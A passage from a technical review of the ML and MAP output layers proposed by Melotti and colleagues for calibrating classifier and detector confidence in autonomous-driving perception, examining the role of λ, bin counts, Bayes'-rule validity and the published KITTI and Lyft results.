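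The object detector YOLOv4, which draws boxes around objects in an image, then multiplies each class score by an objectness score, an estimate of whether the box contains any object. Melotti and colleagues replaced only the class scores, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 whose logits match none of the histograms gets a final score of 0.30 for each class.

### How λ and the number of bins set the confidence

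The authors added λ so that no class would ever get a probability of zero, and also to bring some uncertainty into the prediction. It does far more than tidy up zeros. A little algebra splits the ML score into two parts:

$$s_i^{\text{ML}} = w\,\frac{h_i}{\sum_j h_j} + (1-w)\,\frac{1}{K}, \qquad w = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_j h_j + K\lambda}$$

The layer mixes the normalised heights, with weight $w$, and a uniform distribution, with weight $1-w$. The weight $w$ falls as the logits become less typical of their classes. The result is the same as adding an "other" class with likelihood $K\lambda$, applying Bayes' rule, and then sharing that class's probability equally among the known classes. This is a sensible way to allow for unfamiliar inputs.

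Unfortunately, $w$ depends on how large λ is relative to the heights. In the example the heights sum to 0.12 and $K\lambda$ is 0.03, so $w$ is 0.8 and the ML score of pedestrian is 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.87. In the MAP layer the heights sum to only 0.012, so $w$ drops to 0.29 and the score to 0.52. The evidence for pedestrian over the other two classes is no weaker, because their heights are zero in both layers. With λ = 0, both layers would give pedestrian a score of exactly 1. The score falls only because λ stays the same while the sum becomes ten times smaller. If λ were also ten times smaller, at 0.001, the MAP score would be 0.87 again.

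The MAP score even depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose a second network's logits are always half as large, but its softmax doubles them, so the two networks make identical predictions. The histogram heights stay the same because the bins shrink with the logits, but a Gaussian half as wide is twice as tall. The density of 0.10 becomes 0.20, the product becomes 0.024, and the MAP score rises from 0.52 to 0.63.

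A fixed λ also limits confidence. If the tallest pedestrian bin is 0.15 high, no pedestrian can get an ML score above 0.89. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 4 peaks at about 0.10, and the MAP score cannot exceed 0.56. A network that is right about nearly all typical pedestrians would then be badly underconfident about them.

The ceiling on confidence falls as the number of bins grows, because each bin holds fewer examples. Suppose one class's logits are spread evenly over its histogram, and an image's logit for that class falls inside the range while its logits for the two other classes fall outside theirs. With λ = 0.01, the confidence is 0.91 for 5 bins, 0.71 for 25 and 0.50 for 100. More bins also make the heights noisier. KITTI has 1,025 training cyclists, so a bin with a height of 0.02 holds about 20 of them, and chance would typically shift that count by four or five. In his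 doctoral thesis, *Reducing Overconfident Predictions in Multimodality Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Melotti (2022) plots the same logits with 5, 15, 20 and 40 bins, and the histograms with more bins have more bumps.

One statistical method for choosing the number of bins is to minimise the expected squared error of the density estimate. Melotti and colleagues mention such methods but preferred to choose the number by its effect on classification. Their values of λ vary greatly between experiments. The table below keeps the height at 0.12 and the Gaussian density at 0.10, as in the example, and changes only λ. SECOND is a detector for three-dimensional laser scans, and the detectors' scores are taken before multiplication by objectness.

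| Network and input | λ in ML layer | ML confidence | λ in MAP layer | MAP confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, camera | 0.01 | 0.867 | 0.01 | 0.524 |
| SECOND, laser scans | 0.005 | 0.926 | 0.0001 | 0.984 |
| YOLOv4, depth images | 0.0013 | 0.979 | 0.000017 | 0.997 |
| YOLOv4, camera | 0.0000016 | 0.99997 | 0.00000001 | 0.999998 |

With the values used for the camera detector, an image whose other logits lie outside their histograms gets a score as extreme as any from a softmax. A description of an ML or MAP layer is therefore incomplete without λ and the number of bins.

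The floor that λ creates puts an upper bound on the loss from a confident mistake. If the image in the example turned out to show a cyclist, the loss would be −log 0.067, or 2.7, under the ML layer and 4.1 under the softmax.

### Logits outside every bin

When all of an image's logits lie outside their histograms, every histogram height is zero, so each class gets a score of $\lambda/(K\lambda)$. With three classes, each score is one third for any λ above zero. If λ were zero, the layer would have to divide zero by zero. Melotti and colleagues want equal scores for an object from an unknown class, and the softmax produces them only if the three logits are equal.

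However, the layer cannot distinguish an unknown object from an unusually clear one. Suppose the pedestrian logits of the training pedestrians run from 2 to 22, and a new image has logits of 25 for pedestrian, −12 for car and −10 for cyclist. The car and cyclist logits lie far below their histograms, as expected for a pedestrian, and the pedestrian logit lies just above its histogram. The softmax gives pedestrian a probability within a trillionth of 1, but the ML layer gives each class one third. The predicted class then depends on how the software breaks ties, and most software returns the first class in the list.

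This should happen rarely with familiar objects. If new cyclists produced logits with the same distribution as the training cyclists, the chance that a new cyclist's logit exceeded all 1,025 stored values would be 1 in 1,026. The KITTI test set has 488 cyclists, so the expected number of such cases would be about 0.5.

But the assumption is doubtful. Training raises the correct logit of the examples the network learns from, so new examples tend to have lower logits than the stored ones. They will seldom fall above the histogram's range and will more often fall in its sparse lower part, where they look less typical than they are. Storing logits from held-out images would avoid this but leave fewer examples per bin. KITTI's validation set has 114 cyclists, or fewer than five per bin on average, compared with 41 per bin from the training set.

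An unknown object can also fall inside the histograms. A tram, for example, may well produce a car logit that is normal for cars. If 10% of the training cars share its bin and the other two logits lie outside their histograms, the ML layer classifies the tram as a car with a confidence of 0.85.

### When the predicted class changes

Unlike temperature scaling, the ML and MAP layers can change the predicted class, since a larger logit does not always have a taller bin.

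Suppose the pedestrian logits of training pedestrians cluster around 5, with only 2% in the bin around 9. The car logits of training cars are most often around 8, and that bin holds 15% of them. A new image has logits of 9 for pedestrian, 8 for car and 0 for cyclist, and 0 is outside the cyclist histogram.

| | Pedestrian | Car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.0001 |
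| Histogram height | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0 |
| ML score | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The softmax favours pedestrian, but the ML layer chooses car and gives it a higher score than the softmax gave pedestrian. The ML layer scores pedestrian lower because the pedestrian logit is higher than usual for a pedestrian. A lower pedestrian logit, such as 5, might have given a much higher ML score for that class.

Melotti's thesis contains a more extreme case, in the figure that illustrates how to look up heights. The logits are 3.16 for pedestrian, 27.36 for car and 3.65 for cyclist, so the softmax would give car a probability of almost 1 and the other two classes less than one in ten billion each. The heights are 0.0651, 0.0151 and 0.1551. Dividing them by their sum (the example leaves out λ) gives 0.28 for pedestrian, 0.06 for car and 0.66 for cyclist, so the layer predicts cyclist instead of car.

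The histogram bins in the same figure differ in width between classes, which is a problem when their heights are used to compare classes. The bin containing the pedestrian logit is 1.30 wide, the car bin 2.30 and the cyclist bin 0.66. Every histogram has the same number of bins, so a class with widely spread logits gets wider ones. Melotti and colleagues explain in a footnote to the detection paper that they normalise each histogram so that its probabilities add up to one. The height of a bin is therefore the share of examples in it, and a wide bin collects a larger share than a narrow one at the same density.

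Bayes' rule for a continuous quantity needs densities, so each bin's height must be divided by its width. In the thesis example, this changes the scores from 0.28, 0.06 and 0.66 to 0.17, 0.02 and 0.81. The top class stays the same, but its confidence rises by 0.15 solely because of this division. The top class could also change when the scores are closer.

### How far the ML layer follows Bayes' rule

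Melotti and colleagues present the layers as probabilistic and the softmax as non-probabilistic. The thesis supports this by grouping ordinary neural networks with methods that map an input straight to a class without modelling probabilities. That description does not fit a network trained with cross-entropy, and the thesis itself derives the softmax from Bayes' rule by writing each product of likelihood and prior as an exponential. Justifying the ML layer therefore requires showing that its probabilistic basis is better than the softmax's.

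Bayes' rule compares the likelihood of the same observation under each class. For an image with three logits $x = (x_1, x_2, x_3)$ and equal priors, it compares $p(x \mid c_1)$, $p(x \mid c_2)$ and $p(x \mid c_3)$. The ML layer instead compares $p(x_1 \mid c_1)$, $p(x_2 \mid c_2)$ and $p(x_3 \mid c_3)$. For example, it scores pedestrian by how common the image's pedestrian logit is among pedestrians, and car by how common the image's car logit is among cars. These are likelihoods of different events, so their ratio has no meaning in Bayes' rule.

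The chain rule of probability shows what is missing:

$$p(x \mid c_i) = p(x_i \mid c_i)\; p(\text{other logits} \mid x_i, c_i)$$

The ML layer keeps the first factor and drops the second. For the image with logits 9, 8 and 0, the dropped factor for car reflects that a car hardly ever has a pedestrian logit of 9, which is strong evidence against car.

Statisticians have a method for classifying with a different feature for each class. Tang and He (2016), in *A Bayesian Classification Approach Using Class-Specific Features for Text Categorization*, selected a separate subset of features for each category of text. To make the categories comparable, they used a theorem by Baggenstoss that reconstructs a density over the raw data from a density over a few features. The theorem needs a reference distribution $H_0$, which is the same for all classes. Applied to logits, it gives

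$$p(x \mid c_i) \approx p(x \mid H_0)\,\frac{p(x_i \mid c_i)}{p(x_i \mid H_0)}$$

The factor $p(x \mid H_0)$ is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule. With prior probabilities $\pi_i$, the corrected formula is

$$P(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{\pi_i\, h_i(x_i)/r_i(x_i)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, h_j(x_j)/r_j(x_j)}$$

where $r_i(x_i)$ is the share of all reference examples, from every class, whose logit for class $i$ falls in the same bin. Each height now counts relative to how common such a logit is in general. The widths of the bins also stop mattering, because $h_i$ and $r_i$ refer to the same bin.

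This example uses the earlier image with logits 9, 8 and 0, an equal mixture of the three classes as the reference, and hypothetical frequencies. In the bin around 9, the pedestrian logit occurs for 2% of pedestrians, 0.1% of cars and 0.1% of cyclists, an average of 0.0073. In the bin around 8, the car logit occurs for 15% of cars, 4% of pedestrians and 1% of cyclists, an average of 0.067. Dividing each class's own share by the average for its bin gives ratios of 2.73 for pedestrian and 2.25 for car, and the cyclist ratio is zero. The pedestrian ratio is high because a pedestrian logit around 9, though rare among pedestrians, is much rarer among the other classes. With equal priors, pedestrian gets 0.55 and car 0.45.

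Fitting this version only requires one more histogram per class, or 75 more numbers for three classes, counted from logits already on disk. If the reference is the training set and the priors are the class shares, then $\pi_i h_i / r_i$ is the fraction of examples in the bin that belong to class $i$. The corrected layer then amounts to histogram binning, an older calibration method, applied to logits one class at a time. It would still need smoothing for bins without examples.

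The correction is exact only if, among examples with the same pedestrian logit, the other logits have the same distribution for pedestrians as in the reference. They probably don't, since a real pedestrian with a pedestrian logit of 9 is likely to have a lower car logit than a car with the same pedestrian logit.

A fully correct likelihood requires modeling all the logits together. With 25 bins along each of three axes, a histogram has 15,625 cells per class, and the 1,025 training cyclists would leave at least 93% of them empty. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix needs only nine numbers per class. But with 1,000 classes, each covariance matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries, so one has to share a matrix between classes or simplify it. The same choice arises for class-conditional density heads, which model whole feature vectors.

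### The Gaussian term as a prior

The Gaussian term of the MAP layer is a second estimate of the likelihood, computed from the same stored logits as the histogram. It is not a prior in the sense of Bayes' rule, because the layer evaluates it at the logit of the image it is classifying.

Melotti and colleagues defend the combination by arguing that a histogram and a Gaussian capture complementary information, since their peaks lie in different places. Two estimates of the same density can be better than one, but they should be averaged, because multiplying them counts the same evidence twice.

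If both estimates were accurate, their product would be the square of the likelihood, and squaring makes a classifier more confident. For example, with bins one unit wide, so that heights equal densities, the likelihoods might be 0.10 for pedestrian, 0.05 for car and zero for cyclist.

| λ | ML confidence | MAP confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.611 | 0.471 |

Without λ, the Gaussian term raises the confidence from 0.667 to 0.800. With λ = 0.01, it appears to lower the confidence, because it makes the products so small that λ outweighs them. In this case, if the MAP layer is less confident than the ML layer, the difference is due to λ.

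Normalising each histogram removes the class counts, and the Gaussian keeps only a mean and a variance. Neither layer therefore treats a cyclist as less likely in advance than a car, although cars make up 82% of the KITTI training objects, pedestrians 13% and cyclists 5%.

Equal priors do not give calibrated probabilities on a test set with KITTI's class shares. They can still make sense, such as when missing a cyclist is much worse than missing a car, or when the vehicle will drive where cyclists are common. In the corrected formula, setting the priors and the reference to KITTI's shares changes the top class for the image with logits 9, 8 and 0 from pedestrian, at 0.55, to car, at 0.56.

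The paper's reason for choosing a Gaussian is that it has maximum entropy, and so gives less confident information around the mean and reduces overconfidence. The Gaussian does have the highest entropy of all densities over the real numbers with a given variance, but that entropy measures uncertainty about the value of a logit. Overconfidence concerns uncertainty about the class. The highest-entropy distribution over three classes assigns one third to each, which the ML layer already assumes.

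A Gaussian over logits can strongly favour one class. Suppose every class has logits with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and an image has logits of 10, 2 and 0. The three densities are in the ratio 1 to 0.0003 to 0.000004. Normalising them gives the first class a "prior" of 0.9997 before the histogram is used.

The journal article also says that if both the likelihood and the prior were uniform, the results would resemble those of the softmax. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a constant only turns the MAP layer into the ML layer, apart from the effect on λ. If the likelihood is also uniform, over a range that all classes share, then every class has the same height and gets a probability of one third for any image whose logits fall in that range. Melotti's derivation of the softmax gives the same result, because equal likelihoods and priors give equal exponents and therefore equal probabilities.

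The other possible reading is that each class has a uniform density over its own range of logits. The score then depends only on which logits lie inside their ranges. Moving a logit within its range does not change the score, whereas a softmax responds to every change in the difference between logits. With a very small λ, such a layer would often give scores near 0 and 1, and in that limited sense its results would resemble those of a softmax.

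### Cumulative distributions in place of densities

A later version removes the penalty on unusually high logits. Bastos, da Silva and colleagues, including Melotti and Premebida, replaced both terms with cumulative distributions in *Reducing the False Positive Rate Using Bayesian Inference in Autonomous Driving Perception* (2023). Each term then uses the share of training examples whose logit is at or below the new one, instead of the height of a bin. For the term they call the likelihood, they first smooth the stored logits with kernel density estimation, which places a small Gaussian curve on each logit and averages the curves. For the "prior", they add up the bins of a histogram.

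A cumulative share never falls as the logit rises. Suppose the pedestrian logit of 9 exceeds 98% of the pedestrian logits recorded for training pedestrians, and the car logit of 8 exceeds half of the car logits recorded for training cars. The ML scores are then 0.66 for pedestrian and 0.34 for car, so the prediction again agrees with the softmax. A pedestrian whose logit is above every stored value gets a cumulative share of 1 instead of a height of zero.

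However, the change brings back extreme confidence. Bastos and colleagues use values of λ below one millionth. If one logit is above its range and the other two are below theirs, the confidence is about 0.999998. A tram with an enormous car logit would get the same score as a clear car, whereas the original ML layer would have given each class one third.

A cumulative share is also not a likelihood. It is 0.5 at the median car logit, where cars are typically most common, and close to 1 at a logit that very few cars reach. Bastos and colleagues add that the two models' roles could be reversed, which would make no sense if one really described the classes before the image is seen and the other described the image.

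They chose the parameters with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best settings found so far. For the MAP layer, it selected 3 bins for every class with one image network, and 4, 42 and 40 bins for cars, cyclists and pedestrians with another. Both networks classified the same KITTI images, so differences this large suggest that the number of bins is a tuning parameter that reveals little about how the logits are distributed.

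The search minimised the sum $(1 - \text{F-score}) + \text{false-positive rate}$. The F-score combines precision and recall, and both it and the false-positive rate depend only on which class is predicted. Two settings that produce the same predicted classes therefore give the same sum, even if one gives every mistake a confidence of 0.99 and the other 0.4.

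## What the road-scene experiments with ML and MAP layers found

In Melotti and colleagues' experiments, the ML and MAP layers gave far lower scores than the softmax to misclassified objects and to objects from classes absent from training. The F-score fell by at most about one percentage point. But the tables for these experiments don't show how much the scores of correctly classified objects fell, and with one of two object detectors that drop was severe.

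### Classifying cropped road users

Melotti and colleagues trained a slimmed-down version of Inception V3, a convolutional image network, to tell pedestrians, cars and cyclists apart in images cropped from driving recordings. Some were camera images, and others were depth images made by projecting laser scans onto the image plane and filling the gaps between the points. After training the network with a softmax layer, they replaced that layer and classified the same test images again.

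The KITTI test set had 8,620 cars, 1,346 pedestrians and 488 cyclists. Another 4,786 objects came from classes that were not in the network's training data: 2,914 vans, 1,094 trucks, 511 trams, 222 seated people and 45 trees and lampposts. The Lyft test set was about 20 times larger, with 211,449 objects from the three trained classes. Its objects from other classes were mostly trucks, buses and other vehicles.

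| Images | F-score, softmax | F-score, ML | F-score, MAP | Mean score on untrained classes, softmax | ML | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI camera | 95.89 | 94.85 | 95.07 | 0.983 | 0.708 | 0.397 |
| KITTI depth | 90.29 | 89.70 | 89.50 | 0.970 | 0.692 | 0.394 |
| Lyft camera | 92.85 | 92.84 | 92.91 | 0.996 | 0.454 | 0.375 |
| Lyft depth | 90.16 | 89.91 | 89.94 | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.374 |

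The scores for misclassified pedestrians, cars and cyclists fell too. On KITTI camera images, the mean score was 0.853 with the softmax, 0.487 with the ML layer and 0.359 with the MAP layer. In the same order, the means were 0.874, 0.656 and 0.387 on KITTI depth images, and 0.914, 0.574 and 0.398 on Lyft depth images.

The KITTI means for misclassified objects are averages over few cases. In Melotti's thesis, the softmax F-scores for camera images are 99.47 for cars, 96.29 for pedestrians and 91.93 for cyclists. Given the size of each class, these scores imply about 135 mistakes among 10,454 objects, or an accuracy of 98.7%. The ML layer's loss of 1.04 points in F-score also reflects few objects. If the loss came entirely from the cyclist class, about 35 more objects mistaken for cyclists would account for it.

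The F-score hardly changed on Lyft camera images. One possible reason is that Lyft has 7,199 training examples of cyclists, compared with only 1,025 in KITTI, so its cyclist histogram is less noisy.

On KITTI camera images, the ML layer lowered the false-positive rate from 1.60% to 1.21% but worsened the F-score. Both can happen if the rate, like the F-score, is an average over the three classes. The test set has only 1,834 objects that are not cars, so each pedestrian mistaken for a car adds 0.055 percentage points to the rate for cars. It has 9,966 objects that are not cyclists, so each car mistaken for a cyclist adds only 0.010 points to the rate for cyclists. A layer that shifts doubtful cases from "car" to the rarer classes can therefore make more mistakes and still have a lower average rate. The ML layer should shift cases this way because it treats all three classes as equally common.

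For the KITTI depth images, Melotti and colleagues reported a softmax F-score of 89.48 in their 2020 workshop paper and 90.29 in the later journal article. They used 35 histogram bins in the workshop paper and 25 in the article. Yet the means and variances on untrained classes are the same in both papers to three decimals for all three output layers, so the later F-scores and the scores on untrained classes may come from different networks.

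### What a low mean score leaves out

A layer that kept the softmax's choice of class but always reported a confidence of 0.34 would beat the MAP layer on all three measures on KITTI camera images. Its F-score would be 95.89, and its mean score would be 0.34 on both misclassified and untrained objects. It would still be useless, because it would report the same confidence for a clear car as for an untrained object such as a tram.

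Such a layer would score poorly on other measures. Its ECE would be about 0.65, since it is right 98.7% of the time but its confidence is only about one third. Its NLL would be about 1.08, close to the 1.10 that results from giving each of the three classes a probability of one third. Its AUROC for distinguishing familiar objects from those it was not trained on would be 0.5.

A softmax with a temperature of 1,000 comes close to this imaginary layer. With logits in the tens, as in these networks, its confidence would stay below about 0.35 for every image, and its predictions would not change. But the small remaining differences in confidence might still rank cars above trams quite well. The AUROC would then be fairly high, and only ECE or NLL would show that the confidence was far too low. Evaluating an output layer on unfamiliar objects therefore requires checking both how well its confidence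 separates them from familiar objects and how good its probabilities are on the familiar ones.

Melotti and colleagues plot histograms of the scores for correctly classified objects and note that the improvement is less pronounced for this group. Their table has no mean score for the group, no AUROC and no NLL.

In the table, the MAP scores of untrained KITTI objects in camera images have a mean of 0.397 and a variance of 0.004. Whatever the shape of the distribution, a threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject at least about 70% of these objects, which would be a success if most correctly classified objects passed. But λ also caps the scores of familiar objects, at 0.56 in the earlier example, so the scores of the two groups may be close together.

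On KITTI camera images, all three output layers gave objects from untrained classes, such as trams and vans, a higher mean score than misclassified objects from the trained classes. With the ML layer, the mean was 0.708 for the untrained classes and 0.487 for the misclassified objects. A threshold low enough to accept most objects from the trained classes would therefore tend to reject misclassified objects more readily than untrained ones.

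This is less strange given that 61% of the untrained objects are vans, which look much like cars. Assigning the ideal probability of one third to each class discards useful information when the object is a van or a seated person. A planner that treats a van as a car will usually act sensibly, and it should take at least as much care around a seated person as around a pedestrian. Mistaking a tree for a cyclist is a different kind of error, but trees and lampposts make up less than 1% of the set and have almost no effect on the mean. Separate results for each untrained class would be much more informative.

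### How the settings shaped the results

Variants of the MAP layer in Melotti's thesis show how much the scores depend on the layer's design. All versions in the table below classify KITTI camera images with λ = 0.01. One replaces the Gaussian term with a kernel density estimate, and another replaces both the histogram and the Gaussian with their cumulative distributions.

| Output layer | F-score | Mean score on misclassified objects | Mean score on untrained classes |
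|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.89 | 0.853 | 0.982 |
| MAP, histogram and Gaussian | 95.22 | 0.355 | 0.388 |
| MAP, histogram and kernel density | 95.42 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| MAP, cumulative distributions | 95.92 | 0.426 | 0.681 |

Replacing the Gaussian with a kernel density estimate of the same stored logits nearly doubled the mean score on untrained classes and brought the score on misclassified objects almost back to the softmax level. If the kernel estimate gives larger densities than the Gaussian, λ has less effect on the sum, which would explain the rise. In that case, the low scores of the original MAP layer reflect the size of λ relative to the densities more than the network's response to objects such as trams.

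The cumulative version restored the F-score, as expected given that its class scores never fall as the logit rises. It also gave objects the network was not trained on much higher scores than the original MAP layer did.

The thesis also reports results for depth images with λ set to one millionth and only three to eight bins per class. The MAP layer's mean score on untrained objects was 0.672 in that setup, compared with 0.394 in the journal article, which set λ to 0.01. The formula predicts a higher score with a smaller λ, but λ may not explain the whole difference because the underlying networks also differed (the softmax F-score was 92.40 in the thesis and 90.29 in the article).

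The articles and the thesis do not state which data Melotti and colleagues used to tune λ and the number of bins. KITTI's validation set, with 2,438 objects, would have been suitable. If they used the test set instead, the reported F-scores for the new layers are somewhat too high.

The same concern applies to Melotti and colleagues' experiment with EfficientNetB1, a more accurate image network. Its F-score on camera images was 98.67 with both the softmax and the ML layer, and 98.66 with the MAP layer. The researchers had searched exhaustively through combinations of λ and bin numbers for settings that would keep the F-scores practically identical, and settled on 19 bins. The result shows that such settings exist for this network, but not that a user who chose settings in advance would lose no accuracy.

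With those 19 bins, larger values of λ moved the scores of untrained objects further from zero and one. The researchers suggest choosing settings that lower the scores of misclassified objects without harming those of correctly classified ones, and they illustrate this with untrained objects. The final test then needs a second set of untrained objects, preferably from other classes, because the chosen λ may work well only for the trams and vans used to choose it.

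### Calibration and the comparison with temperature scaling

Melotti and colleagues also compared their layers with temperature scaling on familiar objects. The fitted temperatures were 1.31 for KITTI camera images, 2.26 for KITTI depth, 2.46 for Lyft camera and 1.90 for Lyft depth. All four were above one, so the softmax was overconfident in every case, though only mildly on KITTI camera images.

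The researchers used two measures with 15 bins each: the ECE and the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between accuracy and confidence in any bin. Neither the ML and MAP layers nor temperature scaling performed consistently better. The method with the lowest ECE on one kind of image could have a higher maximum error than another method. The maximum error is less reliable than the ECE because a single bin with a handful of predictions can determine it.

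Matching such a simple method would be a modest result for the new layers. The researchers also report that their layers reduced both errors compared with the uncorrected softmax, but for the ECE on KITTI camera images, this is hard to reconcile with the settings they give.

The softmax is right about 98.7% of the time on those images. Even if it always had a confidence of 1, its ECE would be only 0.013. To do better, the ML layer would need a mean confidence within 0.013 of its own accuracy, so about 0.967 if it is right 98% of the time. When the other two histogram heights are zero, which is the most favourable case, the ML confidence is

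$$\frac{h + 0.01}{h + 0.03}$$

where $h$ is the height of the matching bin. This reaches 0.967 only when $h$ is about 0.58, which means that more than half of a class's training examples would have to share one of 25 bins. With a more typical height of 0.1, the confidence is 0.85 and the ECE would be around 0.13, ten times the highest value an overconfident softmax could have here. The MAP layer multiplies $h$ by a density that is usually well below one, which would make the underconfidence worse.

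A fall in the maximum calibration error is easier to believe, because the softmax makes few predictions with mid-range confidence, so its worst bin may hold only a few. With the kernel density version, Melotti reports that the MAP layer had a lower maximum error than the uncorrected softmax, but calls the calibration results as a whole not significant.

### Object detectors

A classifier receives a crop that already contains an object, but a detector must also find the object, and its false positives include boxes drawn around background. Melotti and colleagues tested their layers on two detectors, again with KITTI data. YOLOv4 used camera images, depth images and reflectance images, which record how strongly each surface returns the laser light. SECOND used the three-dimensional laser points directly. Both detectors normally use a sigmoid, which turns each class's logit into a number between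 zero and one independently of the other classes.

The table gives the mean scores of correct detections (true positives) and false positives. The "Gap" column shows the difference between the two means divided by the typical standard deviation of the scores, which is calculated from the published variances. It is only a rough substitute for the AUROC because the scores are far from normally distributed.

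| Detector and input | Output | True positives | False positives | Gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, camera | Sigmoid | 0.947 | 0.788 | 1.6 | 0.007 |
| | ML | 0.950 | 0.806 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| | MAP | 0.950 | 0.806 | 1.5 | 0.005 |
| YOLOv4, depth | Sigmoid | 0.974 | 0.867 | 1.1 | 0.036 |
| | ML | 0.940 | 0.780 | 1.0 | 0.013 |
| | MAP | 0.955 | 0.786 | 1.0 | 0.027 |
| YOLOv4, reflectance | Sigmoid | 0.970 | 0.872 | 1.0 | 0.031 |
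| | ML | 0.934 | 0.795 | 0.9 | 0.013 |
| | MAP | 0.951 | 0.817 | 0.9 | 0.031 |
| SECOND, laser points | Sigmoid | 0.860 | 0.258 | 3.6 | 0.196 |
| | ML | 0.570 | 0.161 | 3.1 | 0.323 |
| | MAP | 0.310 | 0.091 | 2.7 | 0.208 |

On camera images, where YOLOv4 would most often run, both layers raised the mean score of false positives from 0.788 to 0.806. This contradicts the paper's general claim that the layers reduce overconfidence in false positives. The increase is probably due to the tiny λ used for camera images, which allows scores as extreme as a softmax's.

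On depth and reflectance images, the researchers used much larger values of λ. The scores of false positives fell, and those of true positives also fell, but by less. The difference between the two mean scores grew, but the spread of the scores grew proportionally more, so the difference measured in standard deviations shrank slightly.

The ECE of YOLOv4 improved in five of six comparisons and stayed the same in the sixth. The largest improvement was on depth images, where the ML layer reduced ECE from 0.036 to 0.013. On camera images, the sigmoid was already so well calibrated that the change from 0.007 to 0.005 makes little practical difference.

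The area under the precision-recall curve is a better test of ranking. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the score threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the area is large if correct detections score higher than false ones. YOLOv4 has 27 comparisons, one for each combination of three classes, three kinds of input and KITTI's three levels of difficulty. The ML layer increased the area in 18 of them and the MAP layer in 20. Both layers increased it in all nine comparisons for cyclists, by 0.15 to 4.32 points.

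This is the most encouraging result for the layers. A layer that ignores how common each class is may rank cyclists higher because they are the rarest class, but the researchers leave the explanation to future work. The size of the benefit is uncertain. In their other journal article, Melotti and colleagues ran YOLOv4 on KITTI with the same numbers of training, validation and test frames, and the MAP layer raised the area for easy cyclists from 43.24 to 53.63. In the detection paper, it raised the area only from 45.47 to 47.20 on camera images. Differences of this size between two runs should be checked by repeated training, but neither article gives a range over several runs.

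The layers worsened SECOND's results. The ML layer reduced the area in all 27 comparisons. For easy cars in three dimensions, the area fell from 91.80 to 79.40 with the ML layer and to 87.27 with the MAP layer. The MAP layer improved the area in only seven comparisons, all for pedestrians, by at most 0.10 points.

Melotti and colleagues explain that SECOND was not overconfident to begin with. Few of its false positives had high scores, so the new layers had little to correct. They also point out that false and true pedestrians often had similar middling scores, and that reweighting could help separate them. That fits the pattern of the MAP results, although the gains are too small to matter.

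The explanation is plausible, but SECOND was poorly calibrated even though it was not overconfident. Its ECE with the sigmoid was 0.196, nearly 30 times that of YOLOv4 on camera images. If part of this error came from true objects with scores that were too low, lowering those scores further would increase it. The ML layer raised the ECE to 0.323.

For cars in three dimensions, the area fell most at the easy level, by 12.4 points, compared with 7.3 at the moderate level and 4.7 at the hard level. The ML layer's penalty on unusually high logits may explain this pattern. Easy cars are large and unobstructed, so they probably have the highest logits.

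With SECOND, the MAP layer reduced the mean score of false positives to 35% of its former value and that of true positives to 36%. The researchers describe the lower scores for false positives as very desirable in driving, but multiplying every score by 0.36 would have had nearly the same effect on both means without making true and false positives easier to tell apart. Given the published mean and variance, at most about one in five true positives can have a MAP score of 0.5 or higher. A vehicle that ignored detections scoring below 0.5 would therefore miss most of the objects that SECOND had found, so its engineers would need to choose a lower threshold.

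These means also cannot be normalised scores over three classes, because the largest of three numbers that add up to one is at least 0.333. The detector's final scores must include another factor, such as an objectness score.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, describe two recent ways to calibrate a detector: training it from scratch with a new loss, or applying temperature scaling afterwards. In their detection experiments, Melotti and colleagues compared their layers only with the uncorrected sigmoid. Fitting a single temperature might have lowered YOLOv4's ECE just as much.

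### Combining sensors, and later work

If the ML and MAP layers output well-calibrated probabilities, it should be possible to combine their scores from different sensors. Melotti tried this in his thesis by multiplying the scores that separate networks gave to the same object and normalising the result. The table gives the F-scores for KITTI.

| Images combined | Softmax | ML | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|
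| Camera and depth | 96.55 | 96.53 | 96.47 |
| Camera and reflectance | 97.09 | 94.39 | 91.22 |
| All three | 97.08 | 95.21 | 91.41 |

With camera and depth images, the choice of layer made almost no difference. Adding reflectance images improved the softmax's results but made the MAP layer's much worse. The MAP layer's F-score was 91.22, lower than with camera images alone (95.22) or reflectance images alone (92.10). For cyclists, its F-score was 80.33, while the softmax's was 93.97.

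One possible cause is that the two networks' MAP scores were not on a common scale, whereas the softmax scores, though overconfident, were comparable enough to combine well. Melotti used λ = 0.01 for camera images and λ = 0.0001 for reflectance images, so the camera network's MAP scores were much closer to one third than the reflectance network's. When the scores are multiplied, a sharply peaked score from the weaker reflectance network can outweigh a correct but flat score from the camera network.

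All these results come from Melotti and close collaborators. Melotti and Premebida also co-wrote the main later development, the cumulative version that Bastos and colleagues published in 2023. There is no known independent replication.

A useful replication would take little work, because KITTI is public and Melotti and colleagues have released the code for training the network, extracting its logits and computing the ML and MAP layers. Using the logits of one trained network, a researcher could fix λ and the bins on the validation set and then compare AUROC, NLL and ECE for the softmax, the temperature-scaled softmax and both layers.

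## Heads that model how each class is distributed

The ML layer uses one logit per class, whereas a density head fits a density $p(h \mid k)$ to the whole feature vector $h$ for each class $k$ and converts these densities into class probabilities with Bayes' rule. Since it evaluates every density at the same $h$, it compares likelihoods of the same event, as Bayes' rule requires. It also provides the total density of $h$, which measures how typical an input is of the training data.

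### The Gaussian score

Most density heads use Gaussians. If class $k$ has mean $\mu_k$, covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ and prior probability $\pi_k$, its log-score is, up to a constant,

$$s_k(h) = \log \pi_k - \tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma_k| - \tfrac{1}{2}(h-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(h-\mu_k)$$

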